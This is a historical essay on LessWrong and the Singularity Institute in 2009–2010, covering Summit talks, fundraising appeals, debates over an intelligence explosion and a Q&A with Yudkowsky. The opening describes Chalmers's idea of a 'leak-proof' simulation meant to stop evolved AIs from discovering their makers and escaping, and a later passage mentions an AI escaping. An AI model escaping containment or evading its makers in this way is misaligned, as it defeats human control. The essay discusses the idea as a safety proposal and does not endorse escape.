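According to the same journal, Chalmers's talk was by far the best of the first day, though his remarks on ethics were suspect. The press release had said he would discuss uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, but he also discussed how to create an AI. According to the *Popular Science* report, he doubted that copying a human brain would lead to superintelligence, and proposed evolving programs in a simulated world and selecting the cleverest. Once they matched human intelligence, they would build something cleverer inside their own world, and so on. To keep people safe, the simulation would have to be "leak-proof", with its makers controlling everything that went in and making sure that the inhabitants did not discover them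 too early and escape.

Chalmers developed these ideas in a paper, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He put the case for an intelligence explosion in three premises:

1. There will be AI of at least human level before long.
2. If there is, there will be AI above human level soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI above human level, there will be superintelligence soon afterwards.

Each premise holds only if nothing gets in the way, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the next machine. "Before long" could mean centuries, so someone could accept the whole argument and still share much of Aaronson's doubt about dates. Chalmers also conceded that a perfectly leak-proof world would be pointless, because an AI is useful to people only if it affects them, and any effect counts as a leak.

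Yudkowsky spoke near the end of the second day, on cognitive biases and giant risks. *The New Atlantis* (2009) reported that he described several ways people misjudge danger. They think homicide kills more people than stomach cancer, though stomach cancer kills more. They think extinction is unlikely because nobody remembers one, they can't feel the scale of the numbers involved, and in a crowd they wait for someone else to act. He ended by asking why the country spent millions on football and so little on threats to its existence, and concluded that people were crazy.

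The reporter found Yudkowsky condescending and objected that there is no agreed list of existential threats, that people are not as stupid as he made out, and that a society that spent everything on survival would forget what it was surviving for. The last objection is weak, because Yudkowsky could ask for far more spending on these risks and still leave plenty of money for things like football. A commenter compared such spending to insuring a house.

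The disagreement about which threats are real is more serious, and one of Yudkowsky's own examples shows why. In the conjunction fallacy, people find a story more probable when it has more detail, although added detail can't make it more probable. The chance that an AI escapes and then builds a factory cannot exceed the chance that it escapes. The reporter thought the example ridiculous, since an event is easier to believe when someone explains its cause, but that is how the mistake happens. Vivid stories about AI may seem more probable than they are for the same reason. Some of the biases in the talk would lead people to neglect a real danger, while the conjunction fallacy could lead them to exaggerate an imaginary one, so we can't tell from a list of biases which has happened with AI.

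### Eight lives per dollar

Salamon also gave the closing talk, "How much it matters to know what matters: A back-of-the-envelope calculation". Khan's full review of it was "Preach it girl!" *The New Atlantis* reported that she began by arguing that people mostly act out of habit or to fill a role, and would achieve far more if they thought strategically about their goals. Its reporter wondered whether she herself spoke at conferences purely to maximise her income.

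Her calculation became notorious on LessWrong some years later, when readers quoted a slide from the video that put the benefit of $100 of funding at something like 800 lives, or eight lives per dollar. Some repeated this as the value of a dollar given to the institute, although one reader couldn't remember whether she had meant donations to the institute or work on existential risk in general.

If only the roughly 6.8 billion people alive in 2009 count, eight lives per dollar means that $1 million saves 8 million lives on average, equivalent to lowering the chance of extinction by about 0.12 percentage points. If future generations count too, a far smaller reduction gives the same figure. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated in 2009 that VillageReach, a health charity, would save lives for under $1,000 each. At $1,000 a life, Salamon's figure is 8,000 times as many lives per dollar.

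One critic thought that a rough calculation with such a result was probably wrong. Another argued that such a figure starts out very improbable and needs a great deal of evidence to be believable, and that believing sketchy arguments with extreme conclusions is a bad policy. This critic was still waiting for her to write the argument up as a paper. Others thought it unfair to judge her by one number from a video.

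The size of Salamon's estimate does not refute it, because the stakes were enormous and few people were working on the problem. Even if she had overestimated the effect of the money a thousandfold, saving a life would cost $125, still well below the VillageReach figure. This margin for error probably made the argument attractive, but it only covers overestimates of the benefit. If the work did nothing, or brought dangerous AI closer, as mattnewport's list of failed policies might lead one to fear, donations would have no benefit or do harm, however large the margin.

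### Visiting fellows

In early December, Salamon (2009) reported in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* that the April appeal had brought fifteen LessWrong users to a big house in Santa Clara for the summer, where they worked on projects for reducing existential risk. She wrote that working with them had "transformed my world" and felt like learning to think. The institute now wanted more people and would take them at any time of year. It paid for room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but offered no other stipend.

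The projects had changed a little since April. Fellows could work on decision theory "and other non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI", plan a popular book, make videos about AI risk, or edit a website on forecasting. The word "non-dangerous" is consistent with Yudkowsky's relief that nobody had the code for EURISKO. Fellows could also write good posts for LessWrong, where the institute had found them, or improve the site's wiki, and the institute would house and feed them while they did so.

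Salamon now asked for people who were "passionate" about reducing existential risk, whereas being "interested" had been enough in April. She had learned that some brilliant people had not applied because they doubted they were good enough, and she told them, "That kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it." Her practical reason was sound, since missing a good applicant is a much greater loss than the little time it takes to read one more application. But the sentence also puts heavy moral pressure on a hesitant reader to apply for an unpaid position.

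She added to the list of desirable traits any difference from the typical LessWrong user that might help an applicant notice something the others had missed. The institute had recruited its summer group from the readers of one blog, and she evidently saw that they might share blind spots.

### The challenge grant

For the institute's winter fundraising appeal, a group of donors promised to match every dollar that others gave by 28 February 2010, up to $100,000, so a successful campaign would raise $200,000. The money would pay for staff, the Summit, the fellows and the institute's other work. Donors could also direct their gifts to particular projects, many of them academic papers.

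Readers were not sure it was wise to let donors choose which project to fund. One guessed that the general fund would do the most good because the staff knew the work best, though their inside view might also bias them. This reader also noted how little money had gone to anything else. Someone replied that the institute should stop advertising projects that had received $5 of the thousands they needed, since this hardly encouraged other small donors. One donor liked having the choice because he cared mainly about reducing suffering and wanted his money to reflect that instead of the managers' priorities.

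By the last days of February the campaign was $11,840 short, and a reminder on LessWrong prompted several readers to announce donations. One was giving the institute 22.5% of their gross income that year. Another gave AU$400 "toward a catgirl-filled future". A donor in India gave $500, about 3% of their annual after-tax income, and described a powerful AI that helps the world as a "superhero" scenario that might really happen. A donor in Russia had spent almost two months moving $1,450 through an online payment service whose daily limit kept changing.

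A college student asked whether to donate to the institute immediately or pay off student loans first. Donating first made sense if the premium the institute placed on having money now rather than later was higher than the interest rate on the loans. Another reader checked with Michael Vassar, the institute's president, who said that it was higher by any estimate. He may have been right, but he had an interest in the answer because his institute would receive the donation.

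The longest argument was about whether to support more than one charity. Several readers, drawing on the economist Steven Landsburg, argued that donors should give everything to the charity where a dollar does the most good, as long as their gift is too small to change which charity that is. Spreading money around protects an investor from ruin, but a donor who only wants to do the most good on average doesn't have that reason to do it.

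ciphergoth, who had asked in May why the site so rarely discussed existential risk, found the advice hard to swallow. With a lot to give, ciphergoth would want to send half to something like GiveWell's charities, in case the fear of AI had some irrational cause. But ciphergoth could not see why doubts about one's own sanity should enter the sum differently from any other doubt. They should not, if the aim is only to maximise the average good done. They should still lower the estimate for AI risk, though, and a large enough doubt would send the whole gift elsewhere. Yudkowsky agreed with Landsburg but said he usually avoided pressing the point, because people's willingness to give was fragile. He had given much the same advice in March.

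The matching offer persuaded at least one reader to send the institute another $900. This donor thought that research against ageing was more likely to succeed than the institute but would achieve less if it did. When someone worried that a cheque might arrive late, another reader doubted that the matching donors would be strict about the deadline.

The campaign reached its target, with $78,455 going to the general fund, leaving about a fifth of the money for named projects. The counter stopped at exactly $100,000, and one reader assumed it could not go higher.

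### How far the site served the institute

Yudkowsky had announced before the site opened that he hoped to recruit some of its readers, so the dispute is about how much LessWrong did for the institute and how openly. The site could be called a recruiting ground on the basis of the April exemption, the fifteen summer residents and the fellows' work on the wiki. In July 2010 *MIRI Call for Volunteers*, whose title now uses the institute's later name, asked for help promoting "sites like singinst.org and lesswrong.com", as if both belonged to the institute.

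Outsiders also learned about the institute through the blog. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) reports that people had asked several times for a view on donating to the institute. The writer knew about its cause only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and conversations with Vassar.

Some readers had begun to question Yudkowsky's own role. In December, *A question of rationality* (2009) asked why he was writing a book about rationality if the world depended on the hard mathematics of Friendly AI. The question implied that either the writing was a distraction or the danger was less urgent than he claimed. His February plan suggests an answer, because a book that attracts mathematicians could be worth more than months of one person's work on the mathematics. Accepting that defence means accepting that the writing was partly recruitment.

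A few days later another post, *An account of what I believe to be inconsistent behavior* (2009), complained about his conduct as the site's editor. One commenter objected to its tone and suggested a separate thread for such complaints, then partly withdrew the objection after rereading the post.

The institute's appeals took up very little of the site. One reader counted 682 posts by 14 December, 108 of them (about 16%) by Yudkowsky. Only a handful of the 682 asked for volunteers, fellows, money or an audience, and readers could ignore the institute if they wished.

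The surviving figures suggest that LessWrong helped the institute more with recruiting than with fundraising in its first year. Fifteen residents was a large number for a small nonprofit, although some may have known the institute before they found the blog. The Summit roughly broke even once the institute counted Vassar's time, though it interested some academics and possible donors. In the February thread, readers reported gifts totaling roughly $8,000, about 8% of the $100,000, including some from earlier in the campaign. The true share was higher, since some readers gave without naming a sum or without commenting, but nobody published how many donors had heard of the institute through each source.

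The institute raised larger sums in later years. In *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), it thanked the donors providing matching funds for that year's campaign. They included Zvi Mowshowitz and Mike Blume, both LessWrong regulars, and a donor listed only as Clippy, the name of a LessWrong user who posted in character as an AI that wanted paperclips.

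## Questions to Yudkowsky and calls for a written case, October 2009 to January 2010

After the Summit, LessWrong's readers kept arguing about how anyone could know whether an intelligence explosion would happen. On 14 October, PhilGoetz (2009) tried to answer this question in *Information theory and FOOM*, using biology and the history of science.

PhilGoetz compared evolution and science as processes that gather information and turn it into the ability to solve problems. About 64% of protein domains, the modules that make up proteins, appeared before complex cells split off from bacteria some two billion years ago. New genetic information has therefore been arriving more slowly, while the intelligence of the animals it produces has risen faster. He wrote that 51% of the information in human DNA could build at best a bacterium, but 95 to 99% could build a chimpanzee. Science seemed to follow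 the opposite pattern. Most measures of its raw output, such as the number of journal articles, doubled every 10 to 15 years, but he estimated that important knowledge had doubled only every 50 to 100 years between 1600 and 1940.

PhilGoetz argued that if an AI got as much out of information as evolution does, it could find vastly more in existing data than people have. He concluded that foom was "just a question of when", though it might be slow because the calculations could need more computing power than the universe can supply.

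He assumed that the information i that evolution gathers in time t grows as log t, while intelligence grows as e^t, which makes intelligence e^(e^i). Raising i from 2 to 3 then raises intelligence from about 1,600 to about 530 million. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on choosing the right function, and he admitted that he had not done the mathematics to support this one.

He also identified the comparison between evolution and science as the weak point. The user gwern addressed this in the best reply, asking why science might not already have learned most of what it could from the data, in which case an AI would soon run out of things to learn too. PhilGoetz answered that this would need a more complicated analysis, which he did not intend to do. Another user, timtyler, complained that people who predict a sudden change never say when the predicted period begins, so nobody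 can prove them wrong. PhilGoetz conceded the point and explained that "six months" in the foom debate had usually meant six months from a proof of concept, or from the moment a project could no longer stay hidden.

### Reference class tennis

In November taw asked whether the record of similar predictions could settle such disputes without any theory. In this method, called reference class forecasting, a forecaster looks at how similar past cases turned out and ignores the details of the new one.

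In *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, taw (2009) wrote that the trouble with reference class forecasting is deciding which cases are alike. Climate scientists, for example, belong to mainstream science, which is usually right, but also to highly politicised science, which taw thought was wrong far more often. Anyone who forecasts disaster also belongs to the "science-y Doomsday predictors", whose record taw considered dismal. Each class gives a different answer, and taw saw no clear rule for choosing among them.

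The post does not mention AI, but Yudkowsky was the first to reply. He called such disputes "reference class tennis" and preferred to look at the causes at work in the particular case. The user CronoDAS objected that people often can't do this, and gave the example of a bright sixteen-year-old in a classroom. If well-funded cranks insisted that a gold atom has 78 protons instead of 79, CronoDAS argued, the student could only judge which side was more credible. taw went further and claimed that even a fairly bad comparison with past cases beats the best causal analysis one can realistically expect.

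As a compromise for cases where the causes themselves are changing, Yudkowsky proposed reasoning about the causes but drawing only rough conclusions, without numbers. taw asked for evidence that this did better than chance. Hanson was also sceptical and suggested collecting old forecasts to see which style of reasoning had been right. That would have been the proper test, but nobody in the thread had the data for it.

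In January taw applied the method of predicting from similar past cases to the Singularity, which he classed with beliefs in the coming of a new world. By his count, none of these beliefs had come true. Readers offered the Industrial Revolution as a counterexample. Yudkowsky's reply was more useful because he explained when the method works. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, as they had with earlier essays. Past essays were a good guide because the new one was much like them. Yudkowsky argued that self-improving AI has no such set of similar cases. Hanson compared it to the invention of agriculture, while Yudkowsky, if forced to choose a comparison, would pick the origin of life.

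This is a good answer to taw's figure of zero, but it does not make an intelligence explosion more likely. If there is no close historical parallel, belief in an intelligence explosion has to rest on the argument about causes, and in 2009 a newcomer would have had trouble finding that argument in one place.

### The paper nobody had written

In a November thread of questions for Yudkowsky, Hanson asked why most academic experts in overlapping fields who had considered Yudkowsky's main arguments did not agree with them.

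Vassar, the institute's president, denied the premise. He attributed most of the disagreement among people with roughly Hanson's views to an attraction to libertarianism, which made a single controlling system sound too evil to accept. Yudkowsky asked who these experts were. Hanson relied on private conversations and would not give names, but he pointed to a panel on the long-term future of AI convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose interim report expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky doubted that the panel's members had done more than make a snap judgment. He said he would listen to anyone who broke the problem into parts and analysed each one, as he thought Chalmers had done at the Summit.

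Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had given them little reason to try, because he had never put his key arguments into a compact paper in the usual style and sent it to a journal, or asked the panel for its reasons. To Hanson it looked like a status contest in which each side waited for the other to approach first. Yudkowsky said that if a senior researcher asked, he would send a book chapter he had written on AI risk and then take the time to collect and summarise his posts, but he did not expect anyone to ask.

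One reader pointed out to Hanson that most biologists reject cryonics, which he believed in, and mostly because they have never given it much thought. Hanson accepted that contrarians are sometimes right, but said the hard part is how an outsider can tell. I think he had the stronger argument on the practical question, since a paper would have taken some months of work and could have shown whether the experts' objections were any good.

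Later that month Kaj Sotala proposed that readers write the paper themselves. He repeated Hanson's complaint and added that the arguments were buried in so many posts that most outsiders could not seriously evaluate them. The philosophy journal *Minds and Machines* was preparing a special issue on transhumanism, cognitive enhancement and AI, and papers of 4,000 to 12,000 words were due by mid-January. Sotala had gathered that Yudkowsky did not think writing the paper was worth his time, so he set up a wiki page that anyone could edit.

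Readers liked the idea but saw problems. One warned that no one would take responsibility for a page open to everyone. Another thought the paper would need endorsements, because critics who answered it might be told afterwards that it had not contained the best arguments. Sotala had planned a second half on Friendly AI but dropped it when Carl Shulman told him that the institute was already writing a paper on that.

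The draft, which nobody seems to have submitted, survives on the LessWrong Wiki as *Singularity paper*. It has an abstract, a few paragraphs on the power and limits of human intelligence, and a reading list with twelve of Yudkowsky's posts. "The question of FOOM", the part that Hanson and other sceptics disputed, has three lines of notes.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and the institute's former director of research, made the same complaint in October 2010. He wrote on his blog that he could find no clear statement of the argument for what he called its "Scary Idea", that an advanced AI built without a proof of safety would very probably end the human race. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, and Anna Salamon published "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". They argued that human-level AI had a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, that far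 more capable AI would probably follow, and that the result could destroy everything people value unless someone controlled it. Their paper was close to the one Sotala had wanted. The 2013 book of Hanson and Yudkowsky's foom debate also included a summary by Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky on how fast an AI might improve itself.

### Thirty questions

Hanson asked his question in a thread started by a user called MichaelGR, who on 29 October had suggested a video interview with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky agreed, and on 11 November MichaelGR opened *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2009) for at least a week. Each comment could contain only one question, so that votes would show what readers most wanted to know. Yudkowsky could ignore any question, however many votes it had.

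The thread drew more than 650 comments. Yudkowsky filmed his replies on 11 December, and MichaelGR put them online on 7 January 2010 in a second post, also called *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*.

Twelve of the thirty questions he answered were about AI, the institute or how to help it. Nine were about Yudkowsky himself, five about rationality, and four about philosophy, mathematics or his fiction. The categories overlapped, since one personal question was how many hours a day he gave to Friendly AI, and one philosophical question was whether computer programs could have experiences that matter morally. The personal questions were the most popular, with six of the first eight videos covering such things as his reading, his IQ and his love life.

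Hanson's question is now sixth in the thread, but the videos do not include it. Yudkowsky had already debated it with Hanson in the comments, though people who watched only the videos would not have known that experts disagreed with Yudkowsky.

### How to build it, and when

Yudkowsky said that the institute's goal was to build a Friendly AI and that he was looking for a blueprint. He expected to go through theories that were precise but impossible to run, and to make them practical later. He thought that starting with something imprecise and tidying it up would not give him the guarantee he wanted. He accepted, though, that a program searching for proofs might take an unknown amount of time, as long as everything it reported as a proof was one.

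He saw little future in the rougher methods that Kennaway had defended, and thought their results taught very little about the structure of intelligence. He also did not think the project needed a country's worth of computing power, and believed people imagined it did only because they did not understand the problem. He worried that if the understanding spread, someone would use it to throw together a simpler AI that destroyed the world. He therefore thought it had to stay within a group small enough to contain no defector, and said that saving humanity came down to "nine people and a brain in a box in a basement".

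In November, a user called mormon2 had told Yudkowsky that the institute could not even afford the hardware for a human-level AI. Yudkowsky had answered, "And so the utter difference of working assumptions is revealed." On this point mormon2 has proved much nearer the truth. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 come from large companies with enormous data centres, whose researchers made progress by experiment, without the kind of theory Yudkowsky wanted. Their success does not refute his more important claim that anyone who builds a self-improving AI without a precise theory is doomed.

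When a reader asked for dates and confidence intervals, Yudkowsky declined, saying that any numbers would be made up. He said only that his behaviour implied he did not expect to die of unfriendly AI tomorrow and did not think people could safely take until 2050. The second view looks far more reasonable in late 2026, when AI does a good deal of skilled professional work, than it would have in 2009 to anyone who shared Aaronson's expectation of centuries or millennia.

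He was more willing to guess who would build it. He thought commercial projects were the most likely, including start-ups, hedge funds and companies like Google, followed by academic researchers, the military and ordinary industry. He thought it unlikely that a narrower program would become general without anyone planning it. He was right about commercial projects, and one Chinese AI company, DeepSeek, did grow out of a hedge fund.

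Yudkowsky was asked which programs might be conscious. He said he did not know, but he named some warning signs. One was an AI that could feel something like pleasure and pain and also reflect on its own thoughts. Another was an AI that cared for its own sake about how people treated it. He would also worry if an AI spontaneously began to talk about the mystery of subjective experience. Chatbots now readily do so, but they have learned from the writing of people who discuss it, so it is hard to call their talk spontaneous or to treat it as a sign that they might be conscious.

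### Progress, secrecy and ethics

Yudkowsky worked on Friendly AI with Marcello Herreshoff, a younger colleague. They would sit with their notebooks for two or three hours, proposing ideas and finding flaws in them, then break for lunch and do the same again. Yudkowsky needed the next day off. He said he knew of nobody who could replace him, and that if a meteorite killed him, Vassar would take charge and Herreshoff would have to recognise a successor. He considered Wei Dai the outsider who had made the most interesting progress.

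Yudkowsky could point to timeless decision theory and a clearer view of the problems as his progress over the previous five years. In 2009 he and Herreshoff had worked out how to state one problem formally and why the obvious solution failed, but had found only a makeshift way round it. He did not say what the problem was, but it may well have been the one they described in a 2013 paper, that an AI which acts only on what it can prove has trouble trusting a successor that reasons the same way.

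Yudkowsky said that most of the real progress was "things I'd rather not talk about". One viewer wondered why, arguing that he ought to be pleased if someone else used the work to finish a Friendly AI first, and that anyone who studied it closely enough to misuse it would presumably take the danger seriously. The viewer also considered that the work might be unimpressive. Someone replied that every Friendly AI is also a general AI, and that most of the problem is building a general AI in a particular way. That is a fair reason for secrecy, because progress on Friendly AI would also help people build an unsafe AI. But donors could not tell whether he was withholding valuable results or had none.

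Another reader asked why, if the world was at stake, Yudkowsky would refuse to use a trick that could make anyone support the institute. He replied that he had once urged people to build AI as fast as possible, and could later explain what he had got wrong because he had been honest about his reasons. Someone who had recruited helpers by promising that AI was harmless, he argued, would find it much harder to tell them to stop. He had also taken Friendly AI seriously partly because he felt he owed it to his early funder, Brian Atkins, to follow up a small doubt. He guessed that programmers who tried to act ethically would succeed more often than ruthless ones, though he admitted he had not tried both approaches.

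### What readers could do

The bluntest question came from a reader who had heard Yudkowsky and Thiel at the Summit. The reader asked whether intelligent people now had only two legitimate occupations, working on the Singularity or getting rich on Wall Street to pay for it. Yudkowsky said the answer was essentially yes, and not only for intelligent people. "This is crunch time for the entire human species," he said. He imagined a child born just before a successful Singularity asking its elders what they had been doing. He said the child would not be impressed to hear that they had made art to inspire people to fight global warming, and would ask what global warming was.

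He softened this by saying that someone earning $500,000 a year might do better to live on $100,000 than on $50,000, because a less miserable example would attract more imitators. He said that he could not live purely for the far future himself and that he still held doors open for old ladies. He advised most readers to do whatever they were best at and give money to the institute. Those who knew the issues and could write might work on academic papers or join its internship programme, and a few might be able to do the mathematics.

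In the question thread, Vassar had said that almost no one was able to work on the central problem. One commenter disagreed, arguing that because no field existed yet, any good mathematician who understood the problem could contribute as well as anyone. The commenter added that connecting the problem to existing science would help others start. Vassar invited the commenter to visit. Making that connection would probably have attracted more researchers than telling them that hardly anyone was good enough.

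Yudkowsky's case for donating assumed that the institute might build a Friendly AI in time, which he no longer believes. In 2023 he said that nobody would work out how to align AI with human aims within a few years, and he put his hope in making people more intelligent first, much as Roko had proposed on LessWrong in June 2009. By 2025 he was calling for an international agreement to stop anyone from building superhuman AI.
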